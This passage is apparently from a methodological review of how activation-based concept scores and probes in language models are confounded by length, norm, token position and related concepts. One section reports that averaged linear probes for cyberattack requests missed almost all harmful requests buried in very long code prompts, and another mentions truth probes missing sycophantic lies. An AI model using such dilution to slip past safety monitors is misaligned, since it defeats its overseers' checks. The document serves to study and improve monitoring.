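*Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance of an activation. Activations at a later position also spread over more dimensions than those at an earlier one. A baseline measured on twenty-token texts may therefore be wrong for texts of several hundred tokens, even if none of the texts involves fear.

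Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, deals with a similar problem in a model of computer code. He measures how strongly individual neurons respond to a construct such as a for loop, rather than measuring angles. The Python function "len", for example, might occur on the first line of a short prompt or twenty lines into a longer one, and a neuron's usual level and spread of activation differ between the two places even though the token is the same. Wilam therefore measures both separately for each class of token and each fifth of the prompt. When he used coarser groups, different neurons appeared to carry the construct.

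The same reasoning applies to alignment scores. Centring with a single μ for all positions leaves pos_t in the activation, and any part of pos_t that lies in the plane contributes to the score. The texts averaged to get μ should therefore match the tested text in both position and kind of token.

### Averaging over tokens

Averaging the activations over the whole text avoids choosing a token, but it makes the score depend more strongly on length. For example, a bus timetable contains no fear, but its centred activations might have a steady in-plane component of 3 units because it is full of numbers and place names, while μ comes from ordinary prose. Each token might also have a component of norm 60 outside the plane, which varies from token to token and acts as noise.

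If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging n of them divides its norm by √n, and the score is

c = 3 / √(3² + 60²/n)

The score is 0.05 with one token, 0.45 with 100 tokens and 0.71 with 400. The offset is 3 units in each case, so the score rises only because the noise in the denominator shrinks. With enough tokens, any offset in the plane, however small, would bring the score close to 1.

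A frightening message of 20 tokens could easily score lower than this 400-token timetable. If its noise is the same and fear gives it an in-plane length of 10, more than three times the timetable's, its score is 10 / √(100 + 180) = 0.60.

Real activations don't satisfy the independence assumption. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart in five open models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, after subtracting the mean and scaling the average squared norm to 1. This correlation fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. At large distances it levelled out above zero, because each text has a component that all its tokens share. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found related behaviour in individual features. After a token activated a feature, the feature's signal lasted longer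 in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

Correlation that fades with distance slows the cancellation. If every 20 neighbouring tokens count as one independent sample, averaging 400 tokens reduces the noise only as much as averaging 20 independent ones, and the timetable's score is 0.22 instead of 0.71. A noise component shared by the whole text never cancels, however many tokens the average includes. The last column of the table assumes that such a component lies outside the plane and accounts for a tenth of the noise variance.

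| Tokens averaged | Score, independent noise | Score, a tenth of the noise shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

With shared noise, the score still triples between 1 and 100 tokens but then levels off, so the effect of length is worst when some texts are very short. The score settles at the angle between the plane and everything the text's tokens have in common, including topic, genre and format. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that this shared component grows with depth, so length could affect the scores of the same two texts quite differently at different layers.

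The researcher could instead score every token and then average the scores. The timetable's score would stay at about 0.05 whatever its length, because no noise cancels before she computes the angle. This makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but each token's score is then mostly noise. Chance contributions also don't cancel in the average, because the alignment score can't be negative.

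### From short inputs to very long ones

Averaging causes a different problem when only a small part of a text contains the concept. The best evidence comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes and chose their thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on very long prompts made by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

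| Probe | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 readouts | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The averaged linear probe missed almost every long attack. Its score is the mean of w · x over the tokens, where w is the learned direction and x is a token's activation. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one in 9,000 of the tokens averaged, so the surrounding code determines the result.

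The second probe takes the highest token score on each of 20 learned readouts and adds them up, so surrounding text can't dilute a harmful passage. But a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If one harmless token in 10,000 exceeded a threshold, independently of the others, a 20-token text would be wrongly flagged 0.2% of the time and a 10,000-token text 63% of the time. This probe caught every long attack but also wrongly flagged most of the harmless long prompts.

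Kramár and colleagues got much better results by taking a learned weighted average over each window of ten tokens and using the highest average. Averaging over a short window removes some of the noise from single tokens without letting distant text dilute the score. Training on long prompts also worked, with 1.34% of long attacks missed and 1.17% of harmless long prompts flagged, but it took 22 times the resources.

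These probes don't measure angles, but an alignment score on an averaged activation would be affected by both the dilution seen in them and the cancellation of noise described above. If the frightening 20-token message appeared in the middle of 380 neutral tokens, with no offset and with noise that is independent between tokens, the average would have an in-plane length of 0.5 and noise of norm 3. The score would be 0.16, compared with 0.60 for the message alone. A long text with a faint offset throughout can therefore score higher than a long text that contains a real threat.

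### Unrelated content and the norm

Rescaling a whole activation vector leaves its score unchanged, but adding unrelated content lowers the score because it raises the norm but not the in-plane length. If an activation has an in-plane length of 10 and everything else in it has a norm of 60, the score is 10 / √(10² + 60²) ≈ 0.16. If the rest has a norm of 120, the score falls to 0.08, even though fear contributes the same amount.

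Activation norms differ across layers, models and texts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that norms grow with depth, so a fear component of constant length would score lower in later layers. To measure how much norms vary within a layer, they divided the norm's standard deviation by its mean, using activations from three quarters of the way through each of seven models. The texts came from ten collections, including news articles, stories and code.

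| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

At the last prompt token, the norm varies little in the Llama and Qwen models but a lot in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva think the cause is Gemma's extra normalisation steps after each part of a block. The very large figures for all prompt tokens come mostly from the first token.

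Differences in norm matter even more after centring, because subtracting a fixed μ makes the angle depend on the original norm. In the earlier invented example, μ had a norm of 80 and its projection onto the plane had a length of 24, so μ scores 0.30. If a text's activation is 1.05μ, centring leaves 0.05μ, a small vector that points the same way as μ and so also scores 0.30.

Real activations contain other components too, which weaken the effect. If a text lacks the concept and has a remainder of norm 60 outside the plane, a shared component 50% longer than usual leaves 12 units in the plane after centring. The score is then 0.17, about the same as the 0.16 that the concept produced in the earlier example. A shared component 50% shorter than usual also gives 0.17, but its projection points the opposite way, so the two texts would seem to lean towards opposite poles. Variation this large is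 plausible in Gemma. In the other models, a change of 8% is more typical at the last token and would give a score of only 0.03.

The researcher can avoid this by scaling every activation to norm 1 before computing and subtracting the average. Two activations that differ only in norm then become identical. Unrelated content still dilutes the score, because it changes the activation's direction as well as its norm.

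### The first token and other massive activations

A few tokens have norms so large that they can dominate any average that includes them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few vector entries can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Their values stay nearly constant whatever the text is about.

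Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* how the first token gets such a large norm. Attention normally mixes in information from earlier tokens. The first token has none, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This turns the activation towards a particular direction, and an early feed-forward step then greatly amplifies it. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items triggered this amplification when placed first. The amplified activations point in nearly the same direction, with cosines approaching 1. Their large values persist through the middle layers, where researchers often look for concepts, until a late step cancels them.

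Suppose ordinary tokens have norms of about 100 and the first token has a norm of 10,000. (*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) puts the ratio in the hundreds or even thousands.) The first token then contributes a vector of norm 500 to an average over 20 tokens, far more than all the others combined, and one of norm 400 to an average over 25. If the calm prompts had 20 tokens and the fearful ones 25, the difference in length would contribute 100 units to the contrast direction, compared with perhaps 10 from fear. The resulting plane would mostly measure prompt length.

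Leaving out the first token usually fixes this, but the researcher should check where the large norms occur in her model. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop instead, unless the prompt begins with the special start-of-text token. The size of the activations also depends on the model's design. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest entry in Pythia-410M was 17,536, compared with 378 in a version that adds a learned gate after the attention step.

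Reading only the last token doesn't always avoid the problem either. The prompt "Something heavy was circling the tent, and Priya lay there terrified." ends with its first full stop, which is one of the places where LLaMA2-7B produces a massive activation. The researcher could be reading a vector that is almost the same for every one-sentence prompt. If she adds a second sentence, the last token becomes an ordinary full stop, and the score may change for reasons unrelated to what the prompt describes.

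### Why angles are still a reasonable choice

Given all this, the researcher might prefer to ignore the angle and use in-plane length alone. But the model's own computation provides a good argument for angles. In Llama and similar models, each step reads the activation only after normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write the update as

new h = h + F(√d · h / ‖h‖)

where F is an attention or feed-forward step and d is the number of entries in the vector. The input to F has the same norm however long h is. If unrelated content doubles the norm of h, the fear component that reaches F is half as large, just as it is in the score. The dilution is therefore partly a fact about the model and not only an artefact of measurement.

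This argument supports measuring the angle before centring, because the normalisation step doesn't subtract an average over texts. The norm of h still affects the model's computation, because F adds its output to the original h. Adding 10 units perpendicular to h turns a vector of norm 100 by 5.7° but a vector of norm 200 by only 2.9°.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested directly whether concepts depend on direction or norm. They used the seven models in the table above and four datasets that cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). For each pair of model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the original activations, another on the activations scaled to norm 1 and a third on the norm alone.

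Scaling the activations to norm 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. For example, accuracy on SST-2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 92.5% to 92.4%. Probes that used only the norm were 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to guessing. This was also true in Gemma, where the norm varies much more.

These results are good evidence that the direction of an activation holds nearly all the information that a linear probe can use about these concepts. They don't show that the angle to a plane is enough to detect a concept, because the probes learned a weight for each of the vector's thousands of entries and a single threshold, whereas the alignment score uses two dimensions and discards the sign. None of the datasets was about fear. The norm can also distort a score even if it carries no information about the concept, because the score depends on how large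 the concept's component is relative to the rest of the activation.

Their evidence that the norm matters comes from steering rather than detection. They built each concept direction by averaging and subtracting activations from 256 pairs of completions. While the model generated text, they moved every activation until its cosine with this direction reached a target. They kept that cosine fixed and multiplied the norm by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. They then measured how strongly the output showed the concept, and the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when its predictions are worse.

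| Target cosine | Perplexity relative to the unsteered model, norm unchanged | Norm × 1.2 | Change in task score (points), norm unchanged | Norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At weak settings, the norm made little difference. At a target of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while the task score changed by less than 1.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm affects stability. Two of their methods kept the norm fixed, but one damaged the model's predictions far more than the other, so a fixed norm wasn't enough to make steering stable.

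They suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for the rest of the context, but they don't test this. The update equation suggests another explanation. In models with that design, rescaling an activation affects the output only by altering how much later layers' additions change its direction. A larger norm may help because it gives less weight to those layers' responses to a badly distorted input.

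The perplexity figures show that the models could barely predict ordinary text when steering gave every activation a cosine of 0.7 with one concept direction. This suggests that the models rarely produce such activations without steering. So when a normal sentence like the truck sentence scores 0.7 on a contrast plane, most of the score probably comes from the second axis or from the component that all activations share. This inference is indirect, since the experiments covered only one layer per model and did not test fear.

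### Controls for length and norm

The simplest control is to make the two prompts in each pair equally long, in both tokens and characters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 such pairs, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as an ordinary request, with style and topic also matched. If someone else wrote the texts, the researcher can match the length distributions of the two sets instead. Devbunova sorted her exam-style questions into 30 bins by length and drew a matching number of user messages from each bin, for a total of 1,076 texts of each type.

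Matching length doesn't remove other differences in form. Devbunova's probe still flagged 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when she rewrote them in exam-question format. It flagged none of the conversational prompts she took from a test set. When she trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, the false alarm rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%.

To keep the readout position constant, the researcher could end every text with the same neutral sentence, such as "That was on Tuesday", and read the activation at its last token. She would also have to add neutral text at the beginning so that every text has the same number of tokens. She would then be reading the same token at the same position each time, although that token may carry less information about fear than one in the middle of the frightening passage.

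The researcher can also use padding to test whether length affects the score. Wilam checks whether lengthening a prompt changes his measurements, and doesn't compare prompts of different lengths for any construct that is sensitive to length. She could put 0, 50 and 200 tokens of neutral text before the truck sentence and read the same token each time. If the score changes as much as it does between frightening and neutral sentences, she can't compare texts of different lengths. She should use several kinds of padding, because a soup recipe and a bus timetable might shift the activation differently, and add the same padding to sentences without fear. When she averages over tokens, she should leave out the padding, because including it will lower the score even if the activations on the sentence haven't changed.

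Reporting the in-plane length and the norm next to the score reveals many of these problems. The table lists three of the invented cases, all after centring.

| Text | In-plane length | Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening sentence, one token | 10 | 61 | 0.16 |
| The same, with more unrelated content | 10 | 120 | 0.08 |
| Bus timetable, average of 400 tokens | 3 | 4.2 | 0.71 |

The timetable has by far the highest score, even though its projection onto the plane is the shortest, because its norm is so small. The projection's length can't fully replace the score because it grows whenever the whole vector does, so Richards adjusted for this when he compared planes.

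When exact matching is impossible, the researcher can fit a regression over many texts:

score = b₀ + b₁ · fear + b₂ · log(length) + b₃ · norm

The variable fear is 1 for texts that human readers judge frightening and 0 for the rest. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much higher frightening texts score than other texts of the same length and norm. The effect of length can level off or reverse, so it is safer to group texts by length and give each group its own coefficient than to fit a single straight line.

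A frightening passage might itself raise or lower the norm. If so, holding the norm constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, so she should report b₁ with and without the norm in the equation. Regression also can't correct for length if every frightening text is longer than every neutral one, because the data then contain no comparison at equal length. She has to add some short frightening texts and some long neutral ones.

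## Whether the score separates related concepts and holds up on new text

Suppose the researcher has matched her prompts for vocabulary, length and token position, and frightening texts still score well above neutral ones. Her plane may respond to fear, but it may also respond to danger, distress or agitation, since only her frightening texts contain them. She has also tested it mostly on texts about campers, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

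### How close neighbouring concepts lie

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built contrast directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story had a counterpart for the opposite concept, with the same setting and characters. The researchers averaged a model's activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens.

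Some of these directions are nearly the same. In layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the direction for empathy versus indifference, which puts them 19° apart. The warmth direction also has a cosine of 0.887 with emotional availability versus withdrawal and 0.850 with care versus harm. Its median cosine with all 1,035 other concepts is 0.163. The cosines fall gradually, with no gap between the concepts related to warmth and the rest.

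A text that moves the activation 10 units purely in the warmth direction also moves it 9.4 units along the empathy direction. Adding a second axis can't reduce this overlap.

Two directions this close might just be noisy estimates of the same one. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 and built a direction from each half. The directions from the two halves had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. They then compared this sampling noise with the distance to the nearest other concept, measuring both as sines of angles. For every concept in all three models, the distance was more than 2.4 times the noise, so warmth and empathy have different directions in these models.

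That result took 1,000 stories per side, but a direction can classify well with far fewer, long before it becomes stable. With 8 per side, two independently built directions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, yet each separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 per side, the cosine rose to 0.91 to 0.93 and the AUROC to 0.985 to 0.997.

A simple model shows what this could mean for the researcher's 40 pairs. If each estimated direction is the true contrast plus independent noise that shrinks with the number of examples N, the cosine between two estimates should be about

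N / (N + k)

where k measures how noisy one example is. A value of k ≈ 10.6 fits the figures for both 8 and 128 stories. At N = 40 it gives 0.79, and the cosine between one estimate and the true direction is the square root of that, 0.89, or an angle of 27°. If her prompts are about as noisy as these stories, her fear direction is further from the true one than warmth is from empathy. (Closely matched pairs should do better.) She can check by splitting her pairs into two sets of 20 and comparing the directions. The model predicts a cosine of about 0.65.

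Even with perfectly known directions, it is hard to say which of two neighbours a single text contains. Let x and y be the activation's coordinates along two unit directions with cosine ρ. If the activation contains an amount a of the first concept and b of the second, then x = a + ρb and y = ρa + b. Solving for a gives

a = (x − ρy) / (1 − ρ²)

For the text with 10 units of warmth and no empathy, this correctly returns 10 and 0. But unrelated content adds noise to x and y. If that noise is equally large in every direction, solving for a multiplies it by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 3 at ρ = 0.943. The split-half test avoids this problem because it averages over hundreds of stories, but a detector has to work on one text.

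### Families of concepts and rival planes

Concepts that aren't near-synonyms can overlap too. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used the context-independent embeddings of Gemma 3 models to build directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each from ten pairs of antonyms. They then measured 301 words along all 28 directions.

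Three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people's ratings of words since the 1950s, with dimensions for good versus bad, strong versus weak, and active versus passive. The models' second dimension, however, is closer to vibrancy than to strength. Their third runs from words like "rapid" and "danger" to words like "calm" and "slow", which suggests that a contrast between fear and calm could partly measure how fast or agitated things are.

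About half of the variation lies outside the three dimensions, so the scales are far from interchangeable. Embeddings also come before the model's first block, so they don't reflect context, which might separate the concepts better. Scherbakov and colleagues' results from later layers suggest that context helps only partly. In layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, four shared directions accounted for 50% of the squared length of all 1,036 concept directions, but it took 46 to account for 90%. The largest shared direction runs from good to bad and accounted for 23% to 25% in each of three models.

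A high score on the fear plane may therefore mean only that a text is unpleasant and agitated. Scherbakov and colleagues gave three models impossible coding tasks, and as the failures accumulated, all three models' activations moved toward the fear end of a calm/fear direction. They see this as consistent with a response to repeated failure, but frustration or general unpleasantness might also produce it. They also caution that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

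The choice of opposite affects which group of related concepts the plane detects. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that a direction for calm, measured against the average of many mostly negative emotions, largely measures pleasant versus unpleasant. Contrasting fear with calm has a similar weakness, because anger, grief and excitement also differ from calm. Contrasting fear with anger would cancel much of what the two share, but the resulting direction would not separate frightening texts from neutral ones well.

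Whitening also reduces overlap between concepts. But when Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the correlation between the models' scales and people's ratings fell by about 20%. In the unwhitened embeddings, scales that people rate similarly tended to have similar directions (a correlation of 0.76). Some of the overlap therefore reflects how the concepts are related, and removing all of it may distort them.

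A more direct check is to score the same text on other planes, built in the same way from prompts about anger, excitement and so on. The raw scores aren't comparable, because each plane has its own baseline. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared several directions, they subtracted each direction's average score on reference text and divided by its standard deviation. The table shows the same calculation for the truck with no brakes, using invented scores.

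| Plane | Score for the truck | Average on ordinary text | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear / calm | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Anger / contentment | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Excitement / boredom | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Hunger / fullness | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The fear plane looks highly specific when compared only with the hunger plane, but its score is just half a standard deviation above the scores for anger and excitement. One sentence isn't enough to show whether that difference is reliable, so the researcher needs many texts that express another strong emotion but not fear, such as a furious complaint about a parking fine, a eulogy or a report of a last-minute goal. If the fear plane also scores high on those texts, she can claim only that it detects strong emotion.

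### Concepts that a plane misses

A plane can also miss part of a concept that varies in more than two dimensions. Suppose panic, dread, stage fright and phobias each move the activation 10 units, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. Averaging them gives a contrast direction whose cosine with each is 0.5, so each kind of fear moves the activation only 5 units along it. A well-chosen second axis captures more of the movement, but since the four directions span four dimensions, a plane can capture at most half of the squared length on average.

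The researcher can measure this kind of disagreement in her own data by scaling each contrast pair's activation difference to length 1 and computing the average cosine between two differences, A. With many pairs, the average cosine between a single difference and the mean of all the differences is about √A. If A is 0.25, a difference's component along the mean direction is, on average, only about half as long as the difference itself.

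A may be low because the pairs are noisy or because the concept points in different directions in different contexts. More examples will help only if the cause is noise. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by using 5 pairs of prompts with each of 100 questions, which gives 500 differences per concept at each layer. For some concepts, the differences agree when the question is the same but rotate from one question to the next, which the paper calls granularity. *Concept definitions*, a companion page that covers 20 concepts, gives granularity as a ratio with A in the denominator. A value near 1 indicates a stable direction, and larger values indicate more rotation.

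Robertson and colleagues describe the average direction for a high-granularity concept as a poor compromise, based on steering experiments in which such concepts did worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds, across 36 datasets of 250 pairs each, that a direction works better for steering when the differences for individual pairs point in a similar direction. The same geometry should make a detector miss texts from some contexts. If fear in a medical letter has a different direction from fear in a tent, a plane built from texts about tents will give the letter a low score no matter how frightened its writer is.

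Concepts can also be curved. As a text goes from mild unease to terror, the activation might change direction as well as move outwards, so a plane built from texts about terrified and calm campers would miss unease. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that concepts are directions. They scaled activations to length 1, compressed them to 50 dimensions with a method that tries to keep neighbours together, and treated dense clusters as concepts. Across the models studied, the clusters covered a median of 45% of tokens. Coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones.

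Specht and colleagues used the clusters to compare layers and models, not to detect concepts in text. A straight cut can often separate a compact cluster from everything else, so finding clusters doesn't show that a plane would miss them. Many of the clusters are also about grammar. In Qwen3-8B, a labelling model classed 53% as syntactic and 40% as semantic. Specht and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some features need several dimensions, but they don't report how often a contrast plane would fail for this reason.

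### AxBench

Most of the possible failures discussed so far are inferred from geometry. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested contrast directions empirically, comparing them with other detection methods, a dozen in all, on 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of sparse-autoencoder features. The tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31.

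Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions in a way that included the concept. The ordinary negatives were the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions, and the same ones were used for every concept. The evaluation used about 72 more examples per concept, including hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a word associated with the concept in an unrelated sense.

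The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the concepts and the four layers.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means (a contrast direction) | 0.942 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
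| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Direction trained only for steering | 0.912 |
| Leading component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |
| First principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 |

The top three methods did not differ significantly, so simple averaging and subtracting did as well as any other method, using only 144 examples. Two methods based on gradients, which trace a classifier's output back to individual tokens, scored below 0.5. The principal component also did poorly. In layer 20 of the larger model, its AUROC was 0.559, barely better than guessing. This matters for contrast planes because researchers often use a principal component as the second axis.

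Unlike an alignment score, Wu and colleagues' contrast-direction score is a dot product with a single direction, so it keeps the sign. They also don't divide it by the activation's norm. They score each token and then combine the scores, but the paper describes the combined score as a maximum in one place and an average in another.

AxBench's hard negatives test whether a detector responds to a word regardless of its sense. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote them, they also test whether the detector is only recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. But the ordinary negatives differ from the positives in both author and topic, and a word counter reached 0.914. None of the negatives is designed to contain a neighbouring concept, so a fear detector could do very well on the benchmark and still flag every angry or excited text.

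Wu and colleagues also tested the methods with 3,600 extra negatives per concept, so about 1% of the texts were positive. The F1 score fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79 for difference in means, from about 0.88–0.90 to 0.52–0.56 for word counts, and from 0.70–0.77 to 0.04–0.16 for the first principal component. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are positive. They chose each threshold to maximise F1, apparently on the same texts they then scored, which would inflate every method's score. The extra negatives were probably ordinary ones, since each concept had at most a few dozen hard negatives.

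Robertson and colleagues later argued that testing every concept at the same few layers, as AxBench does, can make a good direction look bad, because the most useful layer varies between concepts. Their argument is about steering, and the problem may be smaller for detection, since difference in means detected concepts well at all four layers AxBench tested.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether a direction depends on which model wrote the examples. They built directions from one model's stories and tested them on the other's, and the median AUROC stayed between 0.993 and 0.998. Leaving out a whole language or genre gave similar results. Changing the model that wrote the stories rotated the direction by about 30° but had little effect on classification. However, all the stories were synthetic and covered the same contrasts, and counting words in the English stories gave a median AUROC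 of 0.986.

They also searched real text, using 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages from the web. For each side of each concept, they took the 128 texts with the most extreme cosines (the top thousandth) and had a language model judge whether the highest-scoring phrases expressed the concept. In 49% to 54% of these texts, at least one phrase did. The rest didn't clearly express the concept, although there may not have been 128 suitable texts for a rare concept. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each model, which is good evidence that the directions respond to something beyond the synthetic stories. The search doesn't measure how many texts that express a concept scored low.

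### Whether truth directions carry over

Truth is a good concept for testing transfer because researchers can write true and false statements on almost any subject. Bürger and colleagues found that their truth plane carried over to new topics, but other results are less consistent.

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions built from averages work on new datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that sees only the wording, trained and tested on the same datasets. Directions built from statements comparing two numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. The wording classifier was 49% accurate, so shared phrasing can't explain the transfer.

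Accuracy was much worse after a much smaller change of subject, from training statements of the form "x is larger than y" to test statements of the form "x is smaller than y". It was 7% in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model, and the wording classifier got 0%. Statements that begin with a large number tend to be true in the training set and false in the test set. A classifier that has learned this pattern therefore labels every test statement backwards, and the 13B model's direction did almost the same.

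Whether negation reverses a direction can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated versions of the same facts was close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A researcher who tested only simple facts and chose the earliest layer with excellent results would have chosen one where the direction fails on negated facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the language model matters more than the kind of probe, and tests this hypothesis by comparing models of increasing capability.

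A change of format can hurt a probe more than a change of topic. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe to detect correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe used a five-dimensional subspace, which is larger than a plane. On three other question sets, its average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. On HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, which is below chance. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Correctness was easy to read on both datasets, but the two probes read it along almost perpendicular directions (cosine 0.08).

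Studies disagree on whether varied training data solves the problem. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on several datasets together raised the AUROC of instruction-tuned models by 23 to 42 percentage points on two question sets, but barely helped GPT-2. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes carry over well among five types of truth but fail to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type at once did well on all of them. By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that mixed training didn't fix the poor transfer between tasks, and that no combination of directions from other tasks recovered the best direction for a new one.

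These results may be compatible. A probe that works on every domain it was trained on shows that a shared direction exists, but not that anyone could have found it without examples from each domain. Finding it is the harder part for someone who wants to score unfamiliar text. The sycophancy result also suggests that further training can affect how well probes transfer. The base models' probes carried over to sycophantic lies much better than the chat models' did, apparently because further training had moved the representation of these lies away from that of other lies.

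Scherbakov and colleagues' results for emotional concepts suggest that fear might transfer better than truth, but the researcher has to test this. She should hold out whole groups of texts rather than a random fifth of her prompts. For example, she could build the plane without any medical texts and then test it only on medical texts. She should do the same for each format, such as chat messages, news reports and diaries. She should report the worst result as well as the average, because a plane that works on nine formats and reverses on the tenth can still have a good average.

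### Setting a threshold on held-out text

To turn the score into a detector, the researcher needs three separate sets of labelled texts: one to build the plane, one to choose the threshold and one to measure the error rates. If she chooses the threshold and measures the errors on the same texts, the error rates will look lower than they are. All texts from one source should go into the same set, so that near-duplicates aren't split between sets.

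To allow 5% false alarms, she scores the texts without fear in the second set and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. These texts should resemble the ones she will eventually scan, including angry and excited ones in realistic proportions. She then applies the threshold to the third set and counts the false alarms and the fearful texts it catches. If that set has 1,000 texts without fear, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Measuring low rates takes far more data, because even if none of the 1,000 texts sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

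When a concept is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. In the earlier example, with fear in 1% of texts, 90% detection and 5% false alarms, only about 15% of the alarms were right. Catching 95% of the fearful texts instead raises that only to 16%. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of texts with the concept,

share of alarms that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

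An alarm multiplies the odds that the concept is present by d/f, where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If d is 95% and f is 5%, this ratio is 19. Odds of 1 to 99 then become 19 to 99, so the concept is still unlikely to be present. The table keeps d at 95%.

| Texts with the concept | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
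| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

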